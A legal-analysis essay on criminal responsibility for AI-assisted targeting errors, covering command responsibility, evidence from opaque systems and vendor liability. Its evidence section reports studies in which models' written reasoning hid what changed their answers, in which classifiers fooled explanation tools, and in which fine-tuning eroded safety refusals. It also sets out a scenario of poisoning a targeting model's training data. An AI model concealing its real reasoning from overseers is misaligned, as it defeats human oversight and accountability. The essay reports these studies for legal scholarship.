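**Message A** covers the unit's results but not any officer's conduct. In the Bagilishema case, the appeal judges distinguished information about the general situation from information that subordinates might commit crimes, and an average error rate is the first kind. The general therefore had no reason to know. Under Article 28(a), a prosecutor could argue that a reasonable commander who heard of 50 wrong targets would have had someone read the 50 files. Two staff officers could have done this in a few days and would have found the major's two earlier strikes. The defence would answer that armies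 always make some mistakes and that 5% might be better than the unit managed without AI. A court could accept either argument. For the civilian superior, an average does not clearly indicate that anyone committed crimes.

**Message B** is a much more useful warning, but it is still mostly about the software. If the general also knew that the officers had received it and were ignoring it, she might have had reason to know. The message matters more under Article 28(a), because she could use it to decide which sites to check first. If 100 of the 1,000 approved sites had old records, about 41 of those would be wrong, compared with nine of the other 900. A reasonable commander would start with the 100. If the houses in the major's earlier strikes were among them, she would probably have found out about him before Friday, so she should have known. The civilian superior would still not be liable,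 since the message clearly indicates errors and not crimes.

**Message C** is the first message to concern people. Officers ignored a rule that exists to protect civilians, and civilians died. This resembles the example of soldiers who drink before a mission, and it would justify further inquiry even if the chance of a crime seemed modest. The general probably had reason to know. Her lawyers would cite the Krnojelac ruling and argue that a skipped check suggests carelessness rather than a crime, just as a beating does not necessarily suggest torture. That argument would be strong if she had heard that the officers skipped the check because a power cut had closed the database, but weak if she had heard that they were hurrying to meet a quota. Under Article 28(a), she has no good excuse for failing to investigate, and the logs would have led her to the major.

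Article 28(b) remains hard to satisfy even then. A single skipped check is alarming, but it does not clearly indicate that anyone knowingly attacked civilians. If the message included an email in which the major wrote that the family were civilians and that the strike should go ahead, a superior who read that email and did nothing would have consciously disregarded clear information that the major was knowingly attacking civilians.

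All these answers assume that the major committed a crime. Those based on "should have known" also assume that the logs existed and that someone could understand them. If the major had never done anything like this before, an inquiry on Tuesday might have found nothing, and a commander is not responsible for failing to find evidence that did not exist.

### What the general should have done

Even if the general knew of the crimes, she is guilty only if she failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within her power. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a measure is necessary if it is appropriate for preventing or repressing the crimes, and reasonable if it falls within her effective control.

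Limits on use are often the least disruptive measure. After message B, the general could bar the unit from approving any site whose record is more than five years old until someone updates the record. Based on the figures above, this would delay a tenth of the targets and prevent about four-fifths of the errors. It would also have stopped the major's strike on Friday if the record for the house was that old.

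Errors and crimes need somewhat different safeguards. An on-screen warning may help an honest officer who has overlooked something, but the major has already read the file and will click past it. The software can restrain him more effectively by blocking approval until another analyst, whom he did not choose and does not supervise, has confirmed the target from an independent source. He would then have to deceive a colleague or persuade her to join in.

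Officers also need time for these checks. In an eight-hour shift, one officer can check 1,440 names at 20 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. At the slower pace, a unit with 100 names a day would need three officers, which seems reasonable for an army with thousands of staff. A unit with 1,000 names a day would need 21. The general may not have that many officers, but she could still approve fewer targets.

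The military objection is that speed is often the reason for buying the system. In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the American law professor Chris Jenks describes Project Convergence, a 2020 US exercise in which four AI algorithms helped cut the time from detecting a threat to launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A mandatory ten-minute review would erase about half of that gain. That delay may be unacceptable when a missile is on its way, but the objection is weaker when the target is a house that will still be there hours later.

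Civilian-protection staff can look for patterns that an officer reviewing one name at a time will miss. They should report to the general rather than the major, because their findings may make it harder for the major to meet a quota. A commander who lost her civilian-protection team to cuts like those before the Minab strike could not be blamed for failing to use it, but she might have to limit strikes to the number her remaining staff could examine.

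Suspension is the most disruptive measure, and an isolated error would not usually require it. But after message C, the general could halt that unit's approvals while investigators read its logs, and let other units keep working. If the investigators found that the earlier strike was a crime, she would also have to punish those responsible or refer them to prosecutors. Switching to a better model would not be enough, because the officers who skipped the check would still be there.

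### How much Bemba's judges left to the commander

A general who takes some of these measures but not others will probably rely on the Bemba case. Bemba's militia crossed from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into the Central African Republic in October 2002 to support its president, and stayed until March 2003. When reports of murder, rape and pillage emerged, Bemba set up an inquiry, which led to the trial of seven soldiers for looting minor items and small sums of money. He also sent two further missions, gave a speech to his troops, and wrote to the UN's representative in the country.

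The trial judges considered this grossly inadequate. The first inquiry had not pursued reports of rape or questioned suspects about murder, and during one of the later missions, armed soldiers walked among the people being interviewed. The judges said Bemba could also, or instead, have trained and supervised his troops properly, investigated in earnest, given clearer orders, kept the troops away from civilians, dismissed offenders, and shared information with the local authorities.

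In 2018, the appeal judges of the International Criminal Court rejected this approach by three votes to two. They warned against comparing a list of crimes with a list of things a commander could in theory have done, because hindsight makes almost any omission look unreasonable. Commanders may weigh a measure's benefits and drawbacks, including its effect on current operations, and may choose the least disruptive measure if they can reasonably expect it to work. A court must specify what the commander should have done, and the prosecution must tell him in advance which measures it has in mind. Bemba was not properly notified of the claim that he should have redeployed his troops, so he had no fair chance to argue that moving them would have put lives at risk from friendly fire.

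A prosecutor would have to accuse the general in charge of a targeting unit of failing to take a specific measure, because the claim that she should have supervised the AI better would fail. The charge might be that when she received the test report on Monday, she should have blocked approvals of sites with records more than five years old. The general could then reply that she had already ordered a second check for those sites and reasonably expected it to be enough.

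The appeal judges also said that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must let it do its work, and that its poor results do not automatically count against her. Before holding them against her, a court must establish that the inquiry's shortcomings were serious, that she knew of them, that they could be corrected, and that she had the authority to correct them. A general who commissions an audit of her officers' approvals would therefore have some protection if the auditors missed the major. She would lose it if she learned that they had never opened the logs and she did nothing. A self-interested motive does not necessarily count against a commander either. Bemba wanted to protect his militia's reputation, and the judges thought he could want this and still genuinely try to stop crimes.

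The appeal judges also excluded the acts that the prosecution had added too late, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. They reasoned that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might still be adequate against 20. This reasoning could be especially important for AI. If 50 strikes in a month hit the wrong people but only two were crimes, a court that followed it would have to judge whether the general's measures were adequate against those two. The other 48 might show that her targeting process was very poor without showing that she failed to take reasonable steps against crime.

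The two dissenting judges would have confirmed Bemba's conviction (ICC, 2018). An expert writing for the ICC Forum complains that the majority set the bar "quite low" for a provision that requires "all" necessary measures. In *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility*, Amnesty International objects to the weight the majority gave to Bemba's distance from his troops and warns that commanders could use distance to shirk their duties.

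This last criticism matters less for the general, who would find it harder than Bemba to use the argument. His investigators depended on a foreign government for access and movement in a war zone, while her analysts may work in the same building as her. She can change a setting in the software or read its logs without crossing a border. Courts are likely to defer to her judgment of how urgent a strike was or how many officers she could spare, but much less to her explanation of why nobody ever checked the approvals.

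### Is it fair to punish a commander for what she could not predict?

Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that even the "should have known" test asks too much of commanders who use AI. They say it requires commanders to watch their subordinates closely enough to notice signs of coming violations, and that this becomes "impossible" when autonomous systems carry out many tasks at once. They would replace the test with a standard of "reasonability". Armies would have to train people to know the conditions in which a system is safe to use, so that other commanders could judge whether a colleague had acted reasonably. If a violation was foreseeable when the army tested and approved the weapon, the officials who approved it would be liable instead of the commander, which Jenks and Roff call "acquisition accountability".

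In a post for the Lieber Institute, Jenks questions whether it is fair to apply the traditional doctrine to the commander of a weapon that learns new targets while it circles over the battlefield. The weapon he imagines may learn the wrong lesson from an enemy's trick, and no briefing before take-off can tell the commander what it will have learned by the time it fires. Some unpredictability may even be deliberate, because a predictable force is easier to defeat. Engineers and officials also decided how much risk to build into the weapon before she received it. But Jenks does not excuse every commander. In another example, a human pilot and an AI system each mistake a school for a command post, and the commander knows about both mistakes but sends both out again. She can be criminally liable if she knew or should have known that they would violate the law and she could have stopped them.

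Another objection to negligence-based liability is older and unrelated to AI. If the general is convicted under Article 28(a), she shares responsibility for a war crime because she failed to notice something, whereas the major could be convicted only if he knew what he was doing. The judges in the Bagilishema case thought it unfair to convict a superior on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined. Article 28(a) at least gives commanders written warning. It is also defensible to expect more of commanders than of other people, since they choose to take charge of armed forces and have staff whose job is to keep them informed. But a war crime conviction is a severe punishment for inattention, and a fair court should consider how far her conduct fell below that of other commanders.

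The usual reply to the objection about unpredictability is that deploying an unpredictable system is itself a choice. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot defend herself by saying that nobody could have known which child it would bite. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon that she cannot control, cannot reliably predict, or has not tested, though they accept that she cannot be expected to foresee every way a highly autonomous weapon might respond to new surroundings. She also cannot plead that she doesn't understand the technology.

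The reply assumes that the commander had a choice. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Simpson doubts that commanders will often have one, even with decision-support systems. His title refers to a 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game baffled expert commentators, and some later thought that it had won the game. Simpson expects military systems to make similarly strange and brilliant recommendations, such as sending tanks where any textbook would send infantry. A commander can assess such advice only by the system's general reliability, which other people in the army are responsible for establishing. If she uses the system as instructed and it goes wrong, Simpson thinks that she is not to blame and that responsibility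 moves to those who authorised it.

Simpson's argument is persuasive for battle plans but less so for target lists. Nobody can tell whether a surprising manoeuvre is brilliant until it has succeeded or failed, whereas an analyst can often find out who lives in a house before anyone bombs it. A strange recommendation to attack a shopkeeper is therefore a reason to check again. Simpson also excuses only commanders who follow the instructions for use. The general in the hypothetical case brought in the system and set the rules for its use herself, so she made many of the decisions that he assigns to other people. An officer who inherited the system last week, with orders to keep it running, has a much better claim to Simpson's defence.

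Jenks and Roff's word "impossible" fits a weapon that learns in flight better than software that needs a major's approval. The general has to know whether the major reads the files, but she can supervise him without predicting the model's next output. The "should have known" test already limits her duty to what a reasonable commander would have found out. Jenks and Roff's proposal about acquisition officials would fill a real gap, but superior responsibility in its present form could not cover them, because they do not usually command the officers who approve strikes.

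The general chose to deploy the system, so she can be to blame for exposing civilians to a risk she did not understand, but this does not show that she should have known of a subordinate's crime. If the major was honest, a prosecutor would have to show that the general's decision to deploy the system was itself a crime, or rely on a separate offence of negligent supervision where national law has one.

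## How can intent or negligence be proved when the system is opaque?

Any charge against the major or the general, including one of negligent supervision, needs evidence of what they knew and did. Coco warns that many AI systems work in ways their users cannot fully explain, and he expects the difficulty of proving intent to prevent many prosecutions. But "opacity" can refer to several problems, and a court can deal with some more easily than others.

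### Technical, organisational and legal opacity

Technical opacity means nobody can say why a model gave a particular output. The vendor's engineers might be unable to explain why the model gave the shopkeeper a score of 91 and his neighbour, who also had an old phone, a score of 60. Opacity can also make the next mistake hard to predict, but it doesn't hide the score, the outdated database entry, or the fact that the major approved the strike after 20 seconds.

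Organisational opacity means nobody recorded what the system showed to whom. If the major remembers a screen with two confirming sources, the analyst remembers only one, and the software saved no copy of the screen, it may be impossible to tell who is right, even if the program was as simple as a spreadsheet. Guilt often depends on these missing facts. Investigators can still question witnesses, read orders and emails, and use staffing records to work out how much time staff could have spent on each name.

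Legal opacity means the records exist but the law keeps them from a court, a defendant or the victims. An army may classify them, or a vendor may treat its test results as trade secrets. Outsiders can still reconstruct some of the facts, as journalists did for Minab from satellite images and the accounts of anonymous officials, but they can rarely find out what a particular officer read.

Secrecy can also harm the accused. Croatia withheld military documents during the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, whom the Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced to 45 years in prison in 2000. After a change of government, Croatia opened its archives. New evidence helped Blaškić on appeal, and in 2004 the judges cut his sentence to nine years. Under Article 72 of the Rome Statute, a state can refuse to give the International Criminal Court information that would harm its national security. The judges may then infer whatever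 they consider appropriate about the disputed fact.

### What a court can prove without understanding the model

Even when no AI is involved, judges can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer what he believed from what he read, said and did. If a major opens a file that identifies the people in a house as civilians and then approves an AI-recommended strike on it, a prosecutor can argue that he knew who they were without explaining how the model scored the target.

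If a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient whose kidney disease makes it dangerous, a court can decide whether the doctor was at fault even if no scientist knows how the drug damages kidneys. The court needs the warning on the packet, the patient's chart and evidence that the doctor had read both.

The same applies to warnings about a targeting model. To prove that the warned officer was reckless when she approved the strike on the former barracks, a prosecutor needs the report of a 41% error rate at such sites, a list of who received it, and some sign that she read it. The prosecutor does not have to explain why the model confuses barracks with housing.

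Coco describes a disagreement about how much the users of an AI system have to understand. One view is that they should know in some depth how it works and how it will behave in different situations. The other is that this asks too much, and that courts should consider only what users knew about its expected effects in the setting where they used it. The second view is more practical. A pilot can know that a missile tends to miss in fog without being able to explain its guidance system, and a court can find out whether anyone told him this.

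AI may even leave better evidence than older methods of targeting. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accept that black-box systems complicate investigations, but suggest that digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace a decision to the people who made it. A paper target folder doesn't record who opened it or for how long. Software can record both, if the army switches logging on and keeps the results. The most useful records would be these:

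| Record | What it could prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which software made the recommendation, so that experts can test the same one | What anyone believed |
| Inputs | Whether the system held the outdated entry, or evidence against it | Whether the officer saw that evidence |
| Screen display and confidence score | What the system told the officer, and how firmly | How the officer understood the score |
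| Time spent on review | Whether the officer had time to read the file | Whether the officer had checked the target elsewhere |
| Overrides | How often the officer rejected a recommendation | Whether the approved targets were correct |
| Test reports | Which errors the army or vendor had found, and who received the results | Whether the recipients read them |
| Incident reports | Earlier mistakes, and who heard about them | Whether those mistakes resembled the new one |

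Confidence scores are easy to misread. A score of 90 out of 100 may mean that 90% of people with that score turned out to be militants, or only that the person ranks above most others. If the army never compared scores with results, nobody knows which it means. The major's state of mind depends on what he thought the number meant. If his instructors told him that 90 means 90% certain, he may have honestly believed it, even though they were wrong.

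Overrides can show that an officer was not really checking. Suppose that 5% of the recommendations reaching the major are wrong, and that an officer who checked properly would catch half of those errors. Such an officer would reject about one name in 40. If errors are independent, the chance that he would approve 200 names in a row is

0.975^200 ≈ 0.6%.

If the major did approve 200 in a row, he was probably not checking properly. His lawyers could reply that the analyst had already removed the obvious mistakes, so fewer than 5% of the names the major saw were wrong. If that reply fails, the figures are evidence of negligence, but they don't show that he knew the shopkeeper was a civilian.

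### When the court has to test the model

If the defence is that no one could have foreseen the error, the court needs evidence about the model as well as evidence of what people believed and what warnings they received. Suppose the general received no warning, and the model began to misread records from one district after a software update the day before the strike. On a charge of negligence, the court has to decide whether a reasonable commander would have discovered the fault, which depends on how the model behaved and what a test would have shown.

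Experts can often tell whether the army should have caught a fault, even if they can't explain how the model works. If the army kept the updated version and its inputs, the experts can run it on 1,000 old records from the district and count the mistakes. If it gets 400 wrong, a routine test would have exposed the problem, but if it gets only one wrong, the general has a good defence.

The general might also rely on a test the army ran before the strike. Suppose the army tried the model on 300 sites and found no errors. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing that test. A clean result is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, provided the test sites resembled the real ones. But at 1,000 names a month, a rate just under 1% still means nearly ten mistakes. The test result helps the general show that nobody had warned her of a fault,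 but it doesn't show that a mistake was unforeseeable.

Testing the system after the event may be impossible if the vendor has overwritten the old version, staff have changed the database, or the model keeps learning while in use. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Experts would then have to repeat the question many times and report how often the mistake appears.

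Proving sabotage may require a closer look at the model itself. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly alters the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy's soldiers unknowingly use the altered system. If their commander were on trial, experts might have to examine the training data to distinguish sabotage from poor design. Without that examination, any commander could blame a hacker, and one whose system really was sabotaged might be unable to prove it.

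Some scholars would not require proof of fault. Coco cites Christine Carpenter, who argues that strict liability could apply to AI-enabled attacks that count as "ultrahazardous", because the risk is great and uncommon and reasonable care cannot remove it. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the attack involved AI, and a case from Iraq suggests that this can be difficult.

### The February 2024 strike in Iraq

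On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. According to his brother, the strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. That month Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

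Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that the military had carried out a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

The second statement literally means only that the command could not match this strike to Moore's remarks. If the investigators had recorded how staff chose the target, they could have answered the question directly. The first statement is weak evidence too, because finding "no indication" means little unless someone searched for one. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to select targets.

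This is mostly organisational opacity. Better methods of explaining neural networks would not help, because nobody can say whether AI made a recommendation. The missing record could matter in court. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. If AI had proposed the target and the approving officer knew that figure, a prosecutor could begin to build a case for recklessness. Without a record of AI's role, the prosecutor could not connect the figure to the strike.

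AI may also have had no part in al-Rawi's death. He was standing near the car, so a court would want to know whether anyone saw him there before the strike. Video from the aircraft or drone, if it survives, might show that better than any information about the model.

Labelling could prevent some of this confusion. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had adopted Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence. Investigators could rely on such a label if it stayed with the target file until approval. But if a planner copied the coordinates into another program without the label, investigators would face the same confusion as before.

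### Can the model explain its own mistake?

Investigators cannot fully rely on explanations of why a system recommended a target. Some explanations come from tools that estimate which inputs contributed most to a score, and others from a language model prompted to explain its own recommendation in plain English. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race but caused two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, to attribute the results to harmless features.

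In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time, so the reasoning usually left out something that had changed the answer.

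Models did much better in a 2025 test by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that used no hints. The researchers asked pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and then the opposite, and looked for contradictory answers with plausible reasons for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two studies are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers and still fail to mention what influenced them. The hint test is more relevant to a court, since the question is usually whether a particular record caused the recommendation. But newer models have replaced all of these, so experts would have to test the version that the army used.

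The evidential value of the model's reasons also depends on when it generated them. If an investigator asks for them a month after the strike, the model generates a new answer, which the wording of the question may influence. That answer is poor evidence of why the shopkeeper received his score. But if the reasons were on the major's screen before he approved the strike, they are evidence of what he believed. Suppose the summary listed three independent sources as confirming militant activity at the house. That would support his claim of an honest mistake, even if the model had fabricated two of the sources. If the summary instead included a note that nobody had verified the address since 2019, it would help to prove that he had a warning. In both cases, the court can use the text without deciding whether it accurately describes how the model produced the score.

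### Burdens of proof and missing logs

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 67 of the Rome Statute bars judges from shifting this burden to the accused or holding his silence against him. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The same evidence could therefore lead a criminal court to acquit the major and a civil court to award compensation to the family.

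A missing log normally helps a criminal defendant. If nobody knows what was on the major's screen, he gets the benefit of the doubt, and it would be unfair to hold the army's poor record-keeping against him. But if he deleted the log himself, judges could treat the deletion as a sign that he had something to hide. Destroying evidence can also be a separate offence under Article 70.

The general's position is different because she may have been responsible for keeping the logs. If she ordered her staff to switch logging off, a prosecutor could use the order as evidence that she failed to supervise her forces properly. The evidence would be stronger if she gave the order after a complaint about the major. Even then, the missing log does not prove that the major committed the underlying crime.

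Civil courts can more readily count missing evidence against the side that should have kept it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records, and may tell a jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. New EU rules on product claims also help claimants when a company refuses to disclose evidence.

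States do not get the same benefit of the doubt as individual defendants. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state's exclusive control of its territory does not reverse the burden of proof, but allows the victim state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Lawyers could make a similar argument about a state that alone controls the logs of a strike, although the court was considering territory, not data.

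### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In criminal cases, courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so missing evidence can count against the accused. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required a party relying on a computer document to show that the computer had worked properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

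The barrister Stephen Mason notes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that this threshold is low in principle, but hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, could not meet it. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls in their accounts that the software itself had created. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024.

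After the law changed, the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the Post Office had itself argued for the change. Defendants could tell a jury that the figures were wrong, but they could not identify the bug because they had no proper access to the system. Their inability to explain the shortfall looked like evidence that they had taken the money. Probable Futures, a group of researchers who responded to the government's consultation, therefore wants prosecutors and software developers to have to prove that a system is reliable.

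The presumption still stands. The government's consultation closed in April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 in February 2026. By 10 March she had redrafted her amendment so that courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment that day, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through court rules.

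The main objection to reform is that almost all prosecutions rely on computer evidence to some extent. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who supports reform, citing a letter from the minister, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal courts in both countries were still functioning.

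At the same May meeting, the committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The changes would help courts apply existing conditions for hearsay evidence from computers, but would not abolish the presumption. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October and left the part on hearsay unchanged.

Other places are writing evidence rules specifically for AI. Utah's rule on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026). Mondaq's *AI in the Courtroom* explains that a proposed US federal rule responds to the worry that AI-generated evidence might bypass existing reliability standards.

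In a trial over a mistaken strike, the court is more likely to put too much trust in the logs than in the recommendation, which everyone knows was wrong. Suppose a log shows that the major opened the file about the shopkeeper's family at 9.14, but he says he never saw it. A colleague may have been using his account, or the program may record a file as open when it loads in the background. Under the English presumption that a computer was working correctly, the major would have to produce evidence that the log might be wrong, even though the army and the vendor would hold the error reports. The Rome Statute contains no such presumption, but judges might still trust a precise list of times more than an officer's memory.

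The English legal presumption that computers work properly could also help an officer, because it is harder to call him unreasonable for assuming the same. But the presumption gives way to evidence of a fault, and an officer who has seen such evidence should stop assuming the system works properly.

The Post Office investigated the sub-postmasters, prosecuted many of them and controlled the records. An army that investigates its own strike is in a similar position. It might prefer to blame the software to protect an officer, or to blame the officer to keep using the software. During the March debate, the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron asked how a person can make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. A fair trial of the major would let his experts examine the logging software and its list of known bugs. They might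 also need to question the vendor's engineers, who may be the only people who know how serious those bugs were.

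## Can vendors who fine-tuned the model be criminally responsible?

To convict a vendor's engineers, a prosecutor would have to show that they committed a crime, helped someone else commit one, or failed to stop subordinates who did. The engineers may know more about a model's weaknesses than anyone in the army that uses it, but that alone does not make them criminals. "The vendor" is often several companies, each with different knowledge and powers.

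### Who does what to a model

| Role | What its staff can usually know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the base model | General test results and weaknesses, but rarely the customer's targets | The next version, the terms of use, and access if the company hosts the model |
| Fine-tunes it | The training examples, what the labels mean, and the errors in tests of this task | Which mistakes the adapted model makes |
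| Builds it into a targeting system | Which databases feed the model and what officers see on screen | Warnings, default settings and logging |
| Supports it during operations | Live faults, complaints and sometimes the targets themselves | Settings and updates while the war is going on |

One company can fill several of these roles, but in Maven, Anthropic trained Claude and Palantir built it into the system that military staff use. Fine-tuning for armed forces is also under way. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) mentions early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models" at the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close cooperation between the companies and the military, based on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Closer cooperation makes it harder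 for a vendor's staff to say that they had no idea how the customer used the product.

Sometimes the engineers are soldiers. Scharf and Bazzy cite the head of an Israeli technology organisation, who said that reservists from companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft had given the army know-how and access to technology it previously lacked. A general can be an engineer's ordinary military superior while she works on a targeting model in uniform, but usually not after she returns to her company.

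The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, as Hassan and Osman (2023) explain in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility Under the Rome Statute*, so the defendant would be an engineer or a manager rather than the company.

### How fine-tuning changes the errors

A base model has already learned general patterns from a huge amount of text or images. To fine-tune it, engineers give it examples from the customer's task, each labelled with the answer they want. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels more often. The engineers choose the examples, the labels and how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake, and these choices affect which people the model makes mistakes about.

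Suppose the engineers test a model on 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are military and 900 are civilian. The customer complains that the model misses too many military buildings, so the engineers fine-tune it to miss fewer.

| | Military buildings missed | Civilian buildings marked as military | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60 | 20 | 92% |
| After fine-tuning | 10 | 50 | 94% |

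The company can truthfully advertise a more accurate model, although the number of civilian buildings it marks as targets has more than doubled. An engineer who has seen the whole table knows about this increase, but a general who has seen only the last column does not.

Loose labels can do similar damage. One of Yuval Abraham's sources said that the developers of Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on such examples will tend to mark more civil defence workers even when it works as designed. In the shopkeeper's case, fine-tuning could not have corrected the outdated entry about his phone. But if the engineers had removed the dates from the training examples because they looked like clutter, the model could not have learned to give old records less weight.

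Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. In a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on ordinary, harmless instructions and found that the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Those models are now old, but the legal point still holds. The company that trained a base model cannot vouch for a version that someone else has altered, and a fine-tuner cannot rely on the base model's test results. The fine-tuner is usually the only company that has tested the adapted model on the army's task before the army receives it.

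### The head of a company as a superior

A vendor's managers are civilian superiors of their own staff, so they can be responsible under Article 28(b) for crimes that employees commit in their work for the company. They do not, however, command the officers who approve strikes.

The best-known precedent is the case of Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory at Gisovu in western Rwanda. In January 2000 the Rwanda tribunal convicted him of genocide for attacks on Tutsi who had fled to the hills of Bisesero. He had taken part himself, and the judges also held him responsible as the superior of factory employees who joined in. He could hire and dismiss them, so he could have fired the attackers or threatened to, and he could have tried to stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms.

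The judges did not extend this to other people in the region, such as workers on the village tea plantations. They saw Musema as a powerful man, but the prosecution had not proved that he controlled them. The director of an AI company can usually hire and dismiss engineers, so her relationship with them resembles Musema's with his own employees. Her relationship with the major is at best like Musema's with the plantation workers, because the major doesn't work for her, though he may depend on her product and take her advice seriously.

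Musema was present at the attacks, so the judges had little trouble deciding what he knew. A software executive's position is closer to that of Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM. In 2007 the tribunal's appeal judges upheld his conviction as a superior of journalists who had incited genocide on air. Part of the evidence for his control was that he had intervened to stop the station's on-air attacks on UN peacekeepers. He was far from the killing, but he could decide what his staff broadcast. But the broadcasts were themselves criminal, whereas fine-tuning a model to recognise barracks is normally lawful.

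Article 28(b) therefore applies to the director only if one of her own employees commits a crime. An engineer might do so by deliberately training the model to mark civilians as fighters, or by knowingly helping officers commit war crimes. In another 2007 appeal, in the case of the Bosnian Serb officer Vidoje Blagojević, judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a superior can be responsible for subordinates who only aided a crime. If the International Criminal Court agreed, an engineer who knowingly helped the major could be responsible for aiding his crime, and the director could be responsible too if she read the engineer's emails about it and did nothing, but probably not if she never read them.

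### Does an off switch make a vendor a commander?

Suppose the vendor hosts the model and can switch it off within a minute. Without the model, the major would receive no more names, and he could not fill his quota by killing people he knows to be civilians. The vendor can therefore prevent some of the major's crimes, which sounds like effective control.

But the ability to prevent crimes counts only if it belongs to a superior of the people committing them. The judges in Sefer Halilović's 2007 appeal gave the example of a police officer, who may be able to prevent or punish crimes in his district without being the superior of every criminal there. Similarly, an electricity company that can cut the power to a headquarters does not command it. The vendor can switch the model off, but the major can then go back to a card index. The vendor cannot order him to check a file, move him to another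 post or have him disciplined.

Updates and restrictions give the vendor finer control, but only over the software. The vendor could block approvals of sites with old records, for example, and Palantir reportedly added a check for stale intelligence to Maven after the Minab strike. This control can make a vendor's help more useful to a criminal, or its refusal to help more damaging, but it doesn't make the customer's officers the vendor's subordinates.

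An engineer who works at the headquarters could be in a different position if the analysts come to treat him as their boss. Suppose he decides which names they send to the major, tells them when to skip a check, and has anyone who objects removed from the team. A court could find that he has effective control over the analysts, whatever his contract says. The evidence would be that they obey him, and his access to the software would matter much less.

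### What the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows about control

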